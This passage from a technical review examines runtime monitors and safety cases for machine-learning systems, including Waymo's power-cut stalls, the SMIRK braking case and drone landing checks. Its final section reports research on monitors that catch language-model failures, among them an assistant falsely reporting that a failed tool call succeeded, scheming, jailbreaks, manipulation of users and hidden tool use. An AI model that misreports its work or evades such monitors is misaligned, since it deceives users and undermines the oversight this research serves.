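In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor to predict whether a driving model's planned path would cause a collision. In a simulator of dangerous scenarios, braking when the monitor raised an alarm cut one model's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. With a threshold that caught half of the collisions, 95% of alarms were correct in the simulator, but only 46.5% to 63.1% were correct on recordings of real driving, depending on the driving model.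 This is probably partly because collisions were much more common in the simulator, where they made up about half of all samples. The simulator result therefore does not show how often the car would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

### Whether the response improves the outcome

In the robot-arm experiment, freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 critical events with the moving box, however early the alarm came. Better detection alone would not prevent the other 41, which need a different fallback.

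*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) compared fallbacks by returning simulated robots to the same saved moment and trying different responses. In one set of 66 failed attempts, 14 had at least one saved moment from which carrying on had an estimated success chance of at least 50%. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, sometimes let go of the object and then backed away, raised that number to 34. In other conditions, the same script made success less likely.

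They also calculated when it pays to stop a robot and start the task again. In simplified form, the highest worthwhile false alarm rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × (saving per failure caught / cost per false alarm)

where *p* is the share of attempts that fail and *d* is the share of failures caught. If 5% of attempts fail, the monitor catches them all, and each catch saves half as much as a false alarm costs, *f** is 2.6%. In their experiments, even an ideal monitor that recognised every failure at once could afford a false alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%. The costs here are lost time. For a car, the saving would be an avoided crash, which is worth far more than a needless stop, but dangerous encounters are also far rarer than one in twenty.

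For a car, stopping can create a hazard, as in the earlier example of an abrupt stop on a motorway. Engineers use "minimal risk condition" to mean the state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the definition to include a minimum standard. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he says, it arguably belongs in the class of vehicles that still need a person ready to take over.

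### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly one-third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other cars to drive around them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) gives the same explanation.

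There is no evidence that an OOD detector was involved. The company didn't mention one in its public account or its later filing to the state regulator, and the cars had a rule for dark signals. The case is relevant because a request for human help triggered by an OOD alarm would join the same kind of queue.

Waymo (2026) reported in the filing that the first signals failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, and cars waiting for an answer stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had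 to retrieve it.

A safety case that counts a stationary car as safe would leave out the harm that stopped robotaxis cause. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, though it appears to count each stop as a separate car. It also reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

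The problem was hard to foresee from the average workload. The 1,593 stops over 11 hours averaged about 145 an hour. In a post on remote assistance, Waymo (2026) said that in February it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle 8,400 requests an hour. But if 700 cars asked at the same moment, the last would wait five minutes for an answer, even if every agent were free at the start. Alarms in a fleet can share a cause, so developers have to plan for the peak. They also need a fallback that works without a connection, since a power cut can disable mobile networks too.

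Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Its cars can then cross dark junctions without asking remote workers for confirmation, as a company manager explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check, so the safety case needs evidence that unconfirmed crossings are safe. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence, because remote workers had confirmed some of them.

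The change also addresses only one kind of event. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). New state rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). That would help emergency crews reach somebody, but the company still has to be able to move the car.

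### Checklist for the threshold and the fallback

A reviewer can ask the developer to do the following:

1. State the false alarm limit per hour or per trip, and explain why the fallback can bear that many.
2. Repeat the near-distribution test at the final threshold, with the filter switched on.
3. Count false alarms on continuous recordings that include glare, rain and dirty lenses. Shuffled images hide long runs of alarms.
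4. Add the filter's delay to the time budget, and count every late alarm as a miss.
5. Trigger the fallback deliberately where stopping is dangerous, such as on motorways, at junctions and on level crossings.
6. Compare the outcome of each response with the outcome of carrying on, including harm to people outside the vehicle.
7. Work out how many vehicles one event could stop at once, how long the last would wait for help, and what it would do if nobody answered.
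8. Repeat the affected tests after any change to the model, threshold, filter, fallback or staffing.

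## A worked review of one published safety case for emergency braking

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders seldom see how much a detector contributes to one. An exception is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that Swedish researchers and companies built for a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* and released the code and 185 GB of images. They followed AMLAS and reported enough detail for a reader to recalculate most of the results.

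### From radar signal to braking

SMIRK has a deliberately small ODD. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. The system decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. A radar tracks an object and calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is under 4 seconds, YOLOv5, an object detector, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
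3. If it finds one, an autoencoder tries to reconstruct the part of the image inside the box and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor.
4. A few simple rules check for impossibilities, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If no check fails, the car brakes at full power.

If the autoencoder raises an alarm, the car does not brake, whereas in most of the earlier examples an alarm made the vehicle slow down or stop. The autoencoder also runs only after YOLOv5 has found a pedestrian, so it can prevent needless braking but cannot detect a pedestrian that YOLOv5 missed.

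This design follows from the hazard analysis. Borg and colleagues rate missing a pedestrian as a more severe hazard than braking needlessly, which they call "ghost braking", but the driver can control a missed pedestrian by braking. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. In an earlier account of the project, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), Borg, Bronson and colleagues treat false braking as the main hazard and identify rear-end collisions as the danger.

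The resulting requirement is that the component "shall reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". A false positive here would be an animal or a traffic cone that YOLOv5 mistakes for a person. Borg and colleagues omit the words "false positive" when they restate the requirement in the safety argument, so the component has to reject any input that does not resemble the training data.

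If a real pedestrian looks unfamiliar, the system should accept that person under the first version but not under the second. An autoencoder can implement only the second, because its score contains no information about whether the image shows a person. But SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

### Results with and without the detector

The simulator offered eight human figures and five simple shapes. Borg and colleagues divided them between three sets of data so that no figure or shape appeared in more than one:

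| Data | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Engineers who had not helped develop the model led the final verification, and the developers never used the verification images. Both are good practice. The next table compares the verification results with the project's limits. A false positive there is a predicted box that does not match a pedestrian closely enough.

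| Measure | YOLOv5 alone | With the detector | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | at most 0.1% |
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% | at least 93% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | at most 7% |

This safety case depends on the detector, because the component meets all three limits with it but produces twice the permitted number of false positives without it.

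The evidence for that improvement is narrower than one might expect from 208,884 verification images. The results for men, women and children add up to 207,884 images, so only 1,000 show shapes, and these come from 40 simulated crossings, 20 for each shape. YOLOv5 put a pedestrian box on 456 of the 1,000 shape images, and the out-of-distribution detector rejected all 456. Within 80 metres, shapes account for 306 of the 330 false positives, and the detector removed all 306.

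The 0.21% false positive rate therefore depends on how many shapes the test set contains. With 40% as many, YOLOv5 alone would have had a rate of about 0.09% and met the limit without a detector, while more shapes would have made it fail by a wider margin. Neither rate would measure how often the car would brake needlessly on a real country road, where the share of confusing objects is unknown.

Four kinds of shape are also a very small sample of the things a car might mistake for a person. They were not chosen at random, but even if they had been, catching all four would show only, at 95% confidence, that the detector fails on no more than 53% of kinds (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). The four shapes are also very different from near-distribution novelties such as a scarecrow, a shop mannequin or a life-size poster of a person. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator contains only what somebody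 adds to it, which severely limits the variety of non-pedestrians.

The fifth shape, the cylinder, had already influenced the design. The developers included cylinders in YOLOv5's training data, which they found essential for telling people from simple shapes. They set the alarm threshold so that the number of rejected validation images roughly equalled the number of outliers, which were cylinders. They also chose which part of the image to give the autoencoder based on how well it rejected shapes. With the whole image as input, the autoencoder had shown promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but adding a shape changed its score too little. The final test used new shapes, but they belong to the same family as the cylinder.

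The developers switched the detector off for objects closer than 10 metres because its scores could not reliably separate cylinders from pedestrians at that range, which they attribute to a shortage of close-up training images. This matters less at normal speeds, because if the car approaches an object at more than 9 km/h, the object is still over 10 metres away when the time to collision falls below 4 seconds. The gap mainly affects objects that appear suddenly in front of the car. The verification images don't cover this case, because every shape in them crossed at least 10 metres ahead.

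### The construction worker

The detector also rejected real pedestrians. The number of images in which the component missed a pedestrian within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972, a 14-fold increase. The detector added nine missed pedestrians for every false positive it removed, although that ratio also depends on the mix of images in the test.

Over all distances there were 2,762 new misses, all of them within 50 metres. They were distributed very unevenly:

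| Group | Missed by YOLOv5 alone | Missed with the detector | New misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Females | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Children | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Males | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

Borg and colleagues do not say which pedestrian the 2,546 images show, but the division of the data shows that he is the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data. The child is male too, but he has a separate group, and the three groups differ in size by no more than ten images. So 92% of the new misses are images of the construction worker, and nobody like him appeared in the development data.

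YOLOv5 missed the worker in only 0.08% of images, but adding the out-of-distribution detector raised that to 3.8%. The woman in business clothes was also new, but the development data included a woman in business casual and a man in business clothes, and the detector hardly ever rejected her. The worker's clothing may well explain the difference, though the safety case does not examine the cause. If it does, that is a problem, because road workers are among the people a driver is most likely to meet on the carriageway.

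As a novelty detector, the autoencoder was right to reject the unfamiliar worker in these 2,546 images. A benchmark that listed him as a novelty would count those rejections as successes and his acceptance in the other 96% of images as errors. The problem is that SMIRK does not brake for any object the autoencoder rejects, which is safe when the object is a pyramid but dangerous when it is a person.

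The 7% limit on missed pedestrians does not reveal this, because it applies to all three figures together. The child appears in 30,731 images within 50 metres. The worker went through the same 616 scenarios, so he should appear in about as many, and the 2,546 new misses would be about 8% of them. On that estimate, the component would fail the limit for the worker, although it passes easily for the three figures combined. Borg and colleagues checked the children separately, as the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres, but with the detector switched on, the worker is the more troublesome case.

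The count of images may also understate the effect. SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so a single rejected image stops the car from braking for that person for the rest of the encounter. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many encounters had at least one rejection, which the safety case does not report. If a worker walks towards the car at 1 metre per second, the camera records 400 images of him in the 40 seconds he takes to go from 50 metres away to 10 metres away. The new misses could all come from seven such encounters, or they could be spread over all 616 encounters at about four images each.

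### Discrepancies in the reported figures

SMIRK's requirements allow the component to miss a pedestrian two or more times in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images, but the verification report uses a limit of 3%. YOLOv5 alone had two or more misses in 0.13% of sequences, which meets both limits. Adding the detector raised the figure to 2.3%, so SMIRK passes under the report's limit but fails the requirement as written.

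Other discrepancies look like slips. One table gives 2,972 missed pedestrians within 50 metres, but two others give 2,927, which fits the drop in correct detections. The detailed results for children give a total of 4,174 misses, but the parts add up to 4,329. The text also attributes about half of the 330 false positives within 80 metres to children, but the results by distance allow at most 24 on people of any kind. None of these errors changes a conclusion, but a developer should correct them before submitting the safety case for assessment.

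### The case for accepting the missed pedestrians

The best defence of the design is that SMIRK only assists a driver. If it rejects the construction worker, he is no worse off than in front of a car without SMIRK, whereas needless braking creates a new danger. Borg and colleagues adopt this view and state in their safety case that the acceptable response to an alarm is to leave the driver in control.

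That is reasonable if the driver is paying attention, but an emergency brake is most useful when the driver has not reacted, and the fallback then relies on that same inattentive driver. In the 2021 account, the system was meant to request a handover when it rejected an input. In the published design, SMIRK has no driver interface and does not brake when it rejects an input. Even with a warning, the driver would have less than 4 seconds to react.

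The written domain weakens the defence further because it excludes other traffic, and the rear-end collisions that made false braking the main hazard cannot happen on an empty road. The hazard analysis makes more sense for the busier roads that a later version might use, but the existing test results would no longer apply there.

Whether the detector prevents more errors than it causes depends on how often the car encounters shapes relative to workers. On the verification images, it prevented 456 errors per 1,000 images of shapes and caused about 38 per 1,000 images of the worker. If both errors are equally bad, the detector is worth having only if the car sees at least one such shape for every twelve workers. Roadworks would be a natural place to measure this ratio, because cones and workers appear together there.

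### What the driving tests add

Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in the simulator. In all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, the car began braking at the first image after the time to collision fell below 4 seconds. It avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres away, and the car hit the pedestrian despite braking. The car did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with shapes. The team repeated every scenario with random changes of up to 10% and reported that these tests passed too.

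These tests give good evidence on timing, at least on the project's own computer. The longest processing time was 51.6 milliseconds, and the system had 100 milliseconds for each image.

The driving tests give much less evidence about the construction worker. He appears in four of the 25 scenarios, and the car braked for him each time. If the detector wrongly rejected him in 8% of encounters, all four tests would still succeed 72% of the time (0.92^4 ≈ 0.72). Counting the four repeats as independent tests, for a total of eight, lowers this only to about 51% (0.92^8 ≈ 0.51). The driving tests are therefore compatible with the rejections in the image data.

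The simulator makes a better test easy to run. Developers could train the system eight times, leaving out a different figure each time, and count the encounters in which the detector rejects the omitted figure. Eight figures would still cover little of the variety of real people, but the results would show whether the worker is a special case. Developers could also change the response to an alarm, for example by braking gently instead of not braking, and measure both hazards again.

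### A claim that fits the evidence

The published argument concludes that the component meets its safety requirements within its domain. *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, a page by AI Sweden, which hosts the images, goes further and states that the safety case "constitutes proof" that the component achieved its safety goals. By contrast, the project's code repository, RISE's *SMIRK*, forbids any use in real vehicles and limits the safety case to the challenges that machine learning introduces. It assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics and software.

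Henriksson, who helped develop the detector, is also cautious. In *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), he found that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs became increasingly similar as his experiments moved from small images to realistic scenes. He concludes that the experiments are "still too few to provide any generalized consensus".

Borg and colleagues wanted to demonstrate a complete safety case, so they kept the domain minimal. An outsider can find the construction worker only because they were open about their work. Adding even a second pedestrian to the domain would require new evidence, because the rule that an anomaly stays an anomaly relies on there being only one object in the scene. The newer MoreSMIRK images show several people crossing.

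For the system as published, the evidence supports a claim along these lines:

In the simulator, on a clear rural road with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, the detector prevented braking for the four simple shapes tested, at distances of 10 metres or more. It also rejected an unfamiliar construction worker in an estimated 8% of images within 50 metres. When the detector rejects an image, the car does not brake automatically, so the pedestrian's safety depends on the driver. These results do not cover other objects, or people who look different from the figures tested.

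## Use monitors whose coverage can be shown

SMIRK's evidence supports a claim limited to four shapes, one kind of road and a minimum distance. Developers can also start with a claim this specific and build the monitor to fit it. Nobody can measure how often a detector misses "any untested input", but engineers can test the claim that a system does not use its camera model above 50 metres by flying at 49 and 51 metres. The GPS check in the stop-sign example could count towards the safety target for the same reason.

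### Finding people below an air taxi

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built monitors for named conditions into a system that checks a landing pad for people. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe the flight tests, in which a six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi. An object detector searched the images from its downward-facing camera, while four sub-monitors compared the flight with a written ODD:

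| Condition | Limits | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 m | Satellite position and a terrain map |
| Speed | 0 to 10 m/s | Flight sensors |
| Camera angle | Within 10° of vertical | Flight sensors |
| Position | Mapped areas of one airfield | Satellite position |

OOD detection is a separate check on the image. For each frame, the software computes brightness, saturation, entropy (used here as a measure of contrast) and the amount of edges, and compares them with their values in the training images. A Mahalanobis distance over the four numbers can also reveal unusual combinations of them. A switch marks the detector's output as trustworthy only if the flight is inside the operational design domain and the image is in distribution.

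The team made 12 flights and recorded 6,993 images, mostly over mannequins. On some flights they deliberately flew too high, too low or too fast, or tilted the camera by 45°. In a random sample of 587 images, the detector found 51% of the people, and 74% of its detections were correct. Among the images inside the ODD, these figures rose to 87% and 96%.

The detector works much better inside the limits than outside them, but the flights do not show that the limits are in the right place. The planned heights included 40 and 80 metres but nothing in between, and the planned speeds were 5 and 15 metres per second. The team had set the limits using the available training data and engineering judgement. Inside the limits, the detector still missed 13% of the people. The ODD also excludes using the detector in the last 20 metres of an air taxi's descent, so the taxi needs another safeguard against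 somebody walking onto the pad.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The planned height, speed and camera angle were all within limits, so there was nothing to trigger the ODD sub-monitors. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar to those on the other flights, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 without tape. This is good evidence that the image check can detect heavy blur, but it is no evidence that the check would detect a person under an umbrella, who would barely change any of the four numbers.

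In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) show how to set such limits by measurement. They took a Renault model that inspects photographs of welds, tested it on altered images to find where its score dropped sharply, and set the brightness and blur limits there. LNE, a French testing body that had not built the monitors, then tested them on 11,000 images. Depending on the fault, the monitors flagged 90% to 100% of the images with medium or heavy degradation, and 21% to 32% of their alarms were false. A safety case can use these detection rates for the faults and camera tested, but it also needs the model's error rate on the images the monitors let through.

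### Two landing studies from 2026

Dario and colleagues ran three monitors in series on their runway detector. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a landing cone, for instance that the glide path is between 2.2° and 3.8°. The OOD monitor uses DLR's four image properties and rejects an image if any of them is extreme by the standards of the training data. The OMS monitor, which looks for signs that the model is wrong, draws boxes around the last-layer values of correct detections and rejects values outside them. Per 1,000 ordinary test images, the results were:

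| Monitors | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together the monitors catch almost half of the errors, but they reject 408 images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 82 errors. Of the 592 images that pass, 17.7% are still wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The OMS monitor is the most selective, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

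The OOD monitor has a clearer use on degraded images. These are its results at medium severity:

| Degradation | Images the model gets wrong | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness | 45% | 99% | 98% |
| Fog | 26% | 76% | 79% |
| Frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |

The monitor flags correct outputs about as often as wrong ones, because it detects the condition of the image and not the model's mistakes. Detecting the condition is enough to support a claim that the system will not act on images with this much noise, but the same monitor could not support a claim about frosted blur. The OMS monitor caught only 6% of the errors on the noisy images, probably because noise also disturbs the internal values it checks.

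*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* describes a way to check whether the features a model relies on are present inside it. The model locates the four corners of a runway. It is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and describes each one with a list of numbers. The researchers broke these lists down into 512 recurring patterns, at most eight of which are active in any patch.

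They then used images from a flight simulator and three satellite-image services to separate runway structure from visual style. They labelled the half of the patterns whose activity varied least between these sources "contentful" and the rest "stylistic". They scored the model's reliance on each pattern using the output weights and how strongly the pattern is active, and contentful patterns accounted for about 82% of the total. A high percentage alone is weak evidence that a model is good, because a version trained from scratch scored 80% but had a median error of 3.2 pixels on test images instead of 1.9.

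The runtime monitor rejects an image unless enough of the relevant patterns are active. It needed only 34 of the 512 patterns, and 78% of those were contentful. It distinguished crops that contained the runway from crops of the same images with all four runway corners outside the frame, with an AUROC of 0.96. If the scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor would miss about 20% of the crops without a runway at a 5% false alarm rate.

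The result supports only the claim that the monitor can often detect when an earlier stage has cropped the wrong part of the image. The researchers did not test whether it flags large errors when the runway is in view, so a developer would have to measure that separately. They also warn that if all four image sources share an incidental feature, such as clear skies, the method could treat it as runway structure.

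### Monitors learned from the model's failures

Developers can also degrade images on purpose, measure where the model fails, and train a monitor to recognise those conditions. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a classifier that reads German speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy. They applied five levels of haze and five of blur to 4,110 images, which gave 25 test sets and 102,750 images. They then labelled each set by the classifier's accuracy on it:

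| Accuracy | Test sets | Response |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 15 | Drive normally |
| 40% to 70% | 7 | Limit the top speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | Stop or hand over |

A second network learned to predict the label from a single image and was right 92% of the time. Always answering "drive normally" would have scored 60%. The 92% probably overstates its accuracy in new conditions, because the researchers shuffled the images before splitting them into training and test data. Versions of the same photograph, and all 25 combinations of haze and blur, could therefore appear in both.

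The labels also describe conditions, not individual errors. Even a perfect monitor would let the car drive normally in haze that makes the classifier misread 30% of signs, which is far above a failure budget such as 0.002. The thresholds are illustrative, and a developer would have to derive real ones from the safety target.

A monitor like this can support the claim that the car slows down or stops when haze or blur reduces the classifier's accuracy below a stated level. The evidence should come from tests with real haze and dirty lenses, on signs and severity levels left out of training. It should include the share of dangerous images that the monitor labels as normal, since overall accuracy can hide that error. The developer also has to repeat the measurements when the classifier changes, for the reason Terrosi and colleagues showed with their emergency brake.

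### Measuring distance to obstacles

A physical check can cover objects that nobody has listed. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that a car can avoid a collision without knowing what an object is, as long as it knows where the object is. The paper reviews four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the vehicle failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash barrier. In the fourth, the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, the software kept relabelling the pedestrian.

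They use an existing lidar algorithm that involves no machine learning. It compares neighbouring points in each vertical column of laser beams. The slope between two points is about 0° on flat ground and 90° on an upright surface. If the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

Suppose two beams hit an upright obstacle. The slope changes from 0° on the ground to some value *a* between the last ground point and the first obstacle point, and then to 90° between the two obstacle points. The two changes are *a* and 90° − *a*. At least one of them must be 45° or more, which exceeds 10°, so the algorithm detects the obstacle.

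The angles of the beams then determine how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it. For example, a lidar might be 2.18 metres above the road, with neighbouring beams pointing 3.0° and 2.7° below the horizontal. At a distance of 40 metres, these beams are 9 and 30 centimetres above the road, so the algorithm will detect any upright obstacle at least 30 centimetres tall. A car travelling at about 73 km/h can stop within 40 metres if it starts braking at 7 metres per second squared after half a second, so the developer can use the proof to set a speed limit.

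The proof holds only if the obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it, at least one beam hits the ground in front of it, and the beams return to the sensor. Fog, dust and extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent beams from returning. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts the sensor's range by a factor of ten. If the range falls from 75 to 7.5 metres, the safe speed in the example drops to about 26 km/h.

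A developer can claim that the car will detect any solid obstacle above a given size, at a given distance and visibility. The evidence is the proof, tests of the real sensor, and a monitor that measures visibility. This check might have helped with the dummy in reflective strips, because it does not have to recognise a person, but developers would have to test how the strips affect the lidar. It would not help with a misread speed limit.

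### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design pairs a capable but unverified controller, such as a learned one, with a simpler controller that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the simpler controller before the vehicle reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover. This design can support the claim that the vehicle stays within a defined safe region whatever the unverified controller commands.

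To support the claim, developers have to show that the simple controller works from every state in which the switch might happen, allowing for sensor error and delay. They also have to show that the monitor receives the information it needs. A proof that a car can stop for an obstacle 40 metres away does not help if the car has not detected the obstacle, so Bansal and colleagues combine the switch with their lidar check.

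The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes this kind of architecture, but according to Torens and colleagues it leaves the switching thresholds to the developer. They also ask whether the learned component may take over again after a recovery. A brief patch of haze could end the mission if the component can't return, but letting it return could make the system switch back and forth at the boundary. Developers can reduce this switching by requiring a wider safety margin for the learned component to regain control than to keep it.

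*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a learned switching rule that consistently did better in a flight simulator than a rule designed by engineers. But a learned rule brings back the verification problem that the simple controller was meant to solve, unless a fixed limit forces the switch regardless of the rule's output.

### The unforeseen object inside the ODD

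However, monitors for named conditions don't cover the unforeseen inputs that made OOD detection attractive. For example, an air taxi may be flying slowly at 40 metres in clear air, with a clean lens, when its detector misses a person in an unusual costume. All the named monitors would accept the image. Engineers may also struggle to name the right conditions. Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reported difficulty finding suitable ones and warned against relying on monitors alone for safety.

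Distance measurement partly answers this objection because it detects unforeseen objects that are solid and large enough. For the rest, developers can keep a general OOD detector as an extra defence but leave it out of the calculation. Suppose the target is 0.002, the model fails on 0.001 of in-scope inputs, 1% of inputs are out of scope, and named monitors catch 80% of those. The calculated rate of undetected failures is about 0.003, so the system misses its target. The general detector may well reduce the true rate, but nobody can show by how much. The developer would have to narrow the ODD until only about 0.5% of inputs were out of scope, or find another check that can be measured.

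A detector can do harm even if the developer claims no credit for it in the safety argument, as SMIRK's rejections of the construction worker show. The developer should still count its false alarms and any danger from its fallback in full. The detector is easiest to justify if an alarm only makes the system more cautious, for example by slowing the vehicle slightly or saving the recording for review.

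### The narrower argument

For the air taxi, the argument might look like this. The ODD limits are DLR's, and the rest is an illustration.

Top claim: on approaches to listed landing pads, the risk of landing on a person is below the limit set by the hazard analysis.

1. The system uses the person detector only inside its ODD.
   - Evidence: sensor accuracy, and flights just inside and just outside each limit.
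2. In images that pass every monitor, the detector misses at most a stated share of people.
   - Evidence: independently labelled flights, with separate results for clothing, posture and light.
3. The image monitor flags at least a stated share of each named fault, such as blur or glare.
   - Evidence: staged faults on the real camera, with a miss rate for each.
4. During the last 20 metres, a distance sensor detects any solid object above a stated size on the pad.
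   - Evidence: a geometric proof for a downward-facing sensor, and tests in poor visibility.
5. After an alarm, a verified controller stops the descent and flies to a safe alternative.
   - Evidence: trials from the lowest height and highest speed at which an alarm could come, with the least battery charge allowed.
6. The total risk stays below the limit even if every situation not covered above counts as an undetected failure.
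   - Evidence: a cautious estimate of how often such situations occur, with no credit for the general OOD detector.

Any of these claims can become false after release. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose going through the safety case and asking what evidence from operation would contradict each part. For each answer, the developer defines what to monitor and what result triggers a review. In their self-driving car example, the triggers include an unapproved software version, a camera not calibrated for more than six months, and a rate of missed pedestrians 10% above the rate in testing.

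That last trigger needs data from many miles of driving. If the test rate was one miss per 1,000 miles, a fleet that performs as it did in testing still has a 26% chance of two or more misses in any given 1,000 miles. The developer would have to calculate the rate over about 270,000 miles to reduce the chance of a false trigger to 5%.

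## Apply the same review to language models

The argument for the air taxi starts with a list of limits on height, speed and camera angle. A general-purpose language model has no such list, because people use it for almost anything they can put into words. Its training data is vast and outsiders can usually see only part of it, so a reviewer often cannot tell whether a request is unfamiliar. A harmful request can also look ordinary. A careful parent and someone planning a poisoning might both ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

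The model's failures can look just as ordinary. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant tells a user, in the same words a working assistant would use, that it has added "buy groceries" to a to-do list, although the software call that should have added it returned an error.

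The detection claim is easier to state for a narrow product. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news articles that receives a cooking recipe. Many existing detectors still can't be applied directly, because they were designed for classifiers, whereas a language model generates text. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts OOD scores by treating each choice of the next token (a word or part of a word) as a classification. It reports strong accuracy at detecting hallucinations in reasoning tasks. Its target is wrong output, which is closer to model scope than to novelty.

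### What counts as familiar

Developers have trained commercial models on huge collections of unsafe conversations, so researchers struggle to find a failure that is new to those models. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own monitors on restricted data. They started with a guard model, a separate classifier that labels a conversation safe or unsafe, and trained it on 85,164 labelled conversations. They held out seven kinds of failure for testing.

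"Familiar" here means similar to the data used to train the monitor. The underlying language model had probably read about scheming and flattery in its original training, but Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly in later training. This definition is reasonable for testing a monitor, but a developer making a detection claim would instead need a reference set of the kinds of conversation on which the monitored model had passed its tests.

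They added two OOD scores to the guard model. One is the Mahalanobis distance, computed on the guard model's internal activations. The other is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. If it gives the *n* tokens probabilities p_1 to p_n, the usual definition is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i)

They chose the weight of the OOD scores so that the combined monitor caught familiar kinds of harm at least as often as before, and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. They made both choices without using the seven withheld failures. The table shows the share of conversations caught by monitors built on a 9-billion-parameter model.

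| Withheld failure | Guard model alone | With both OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of software tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
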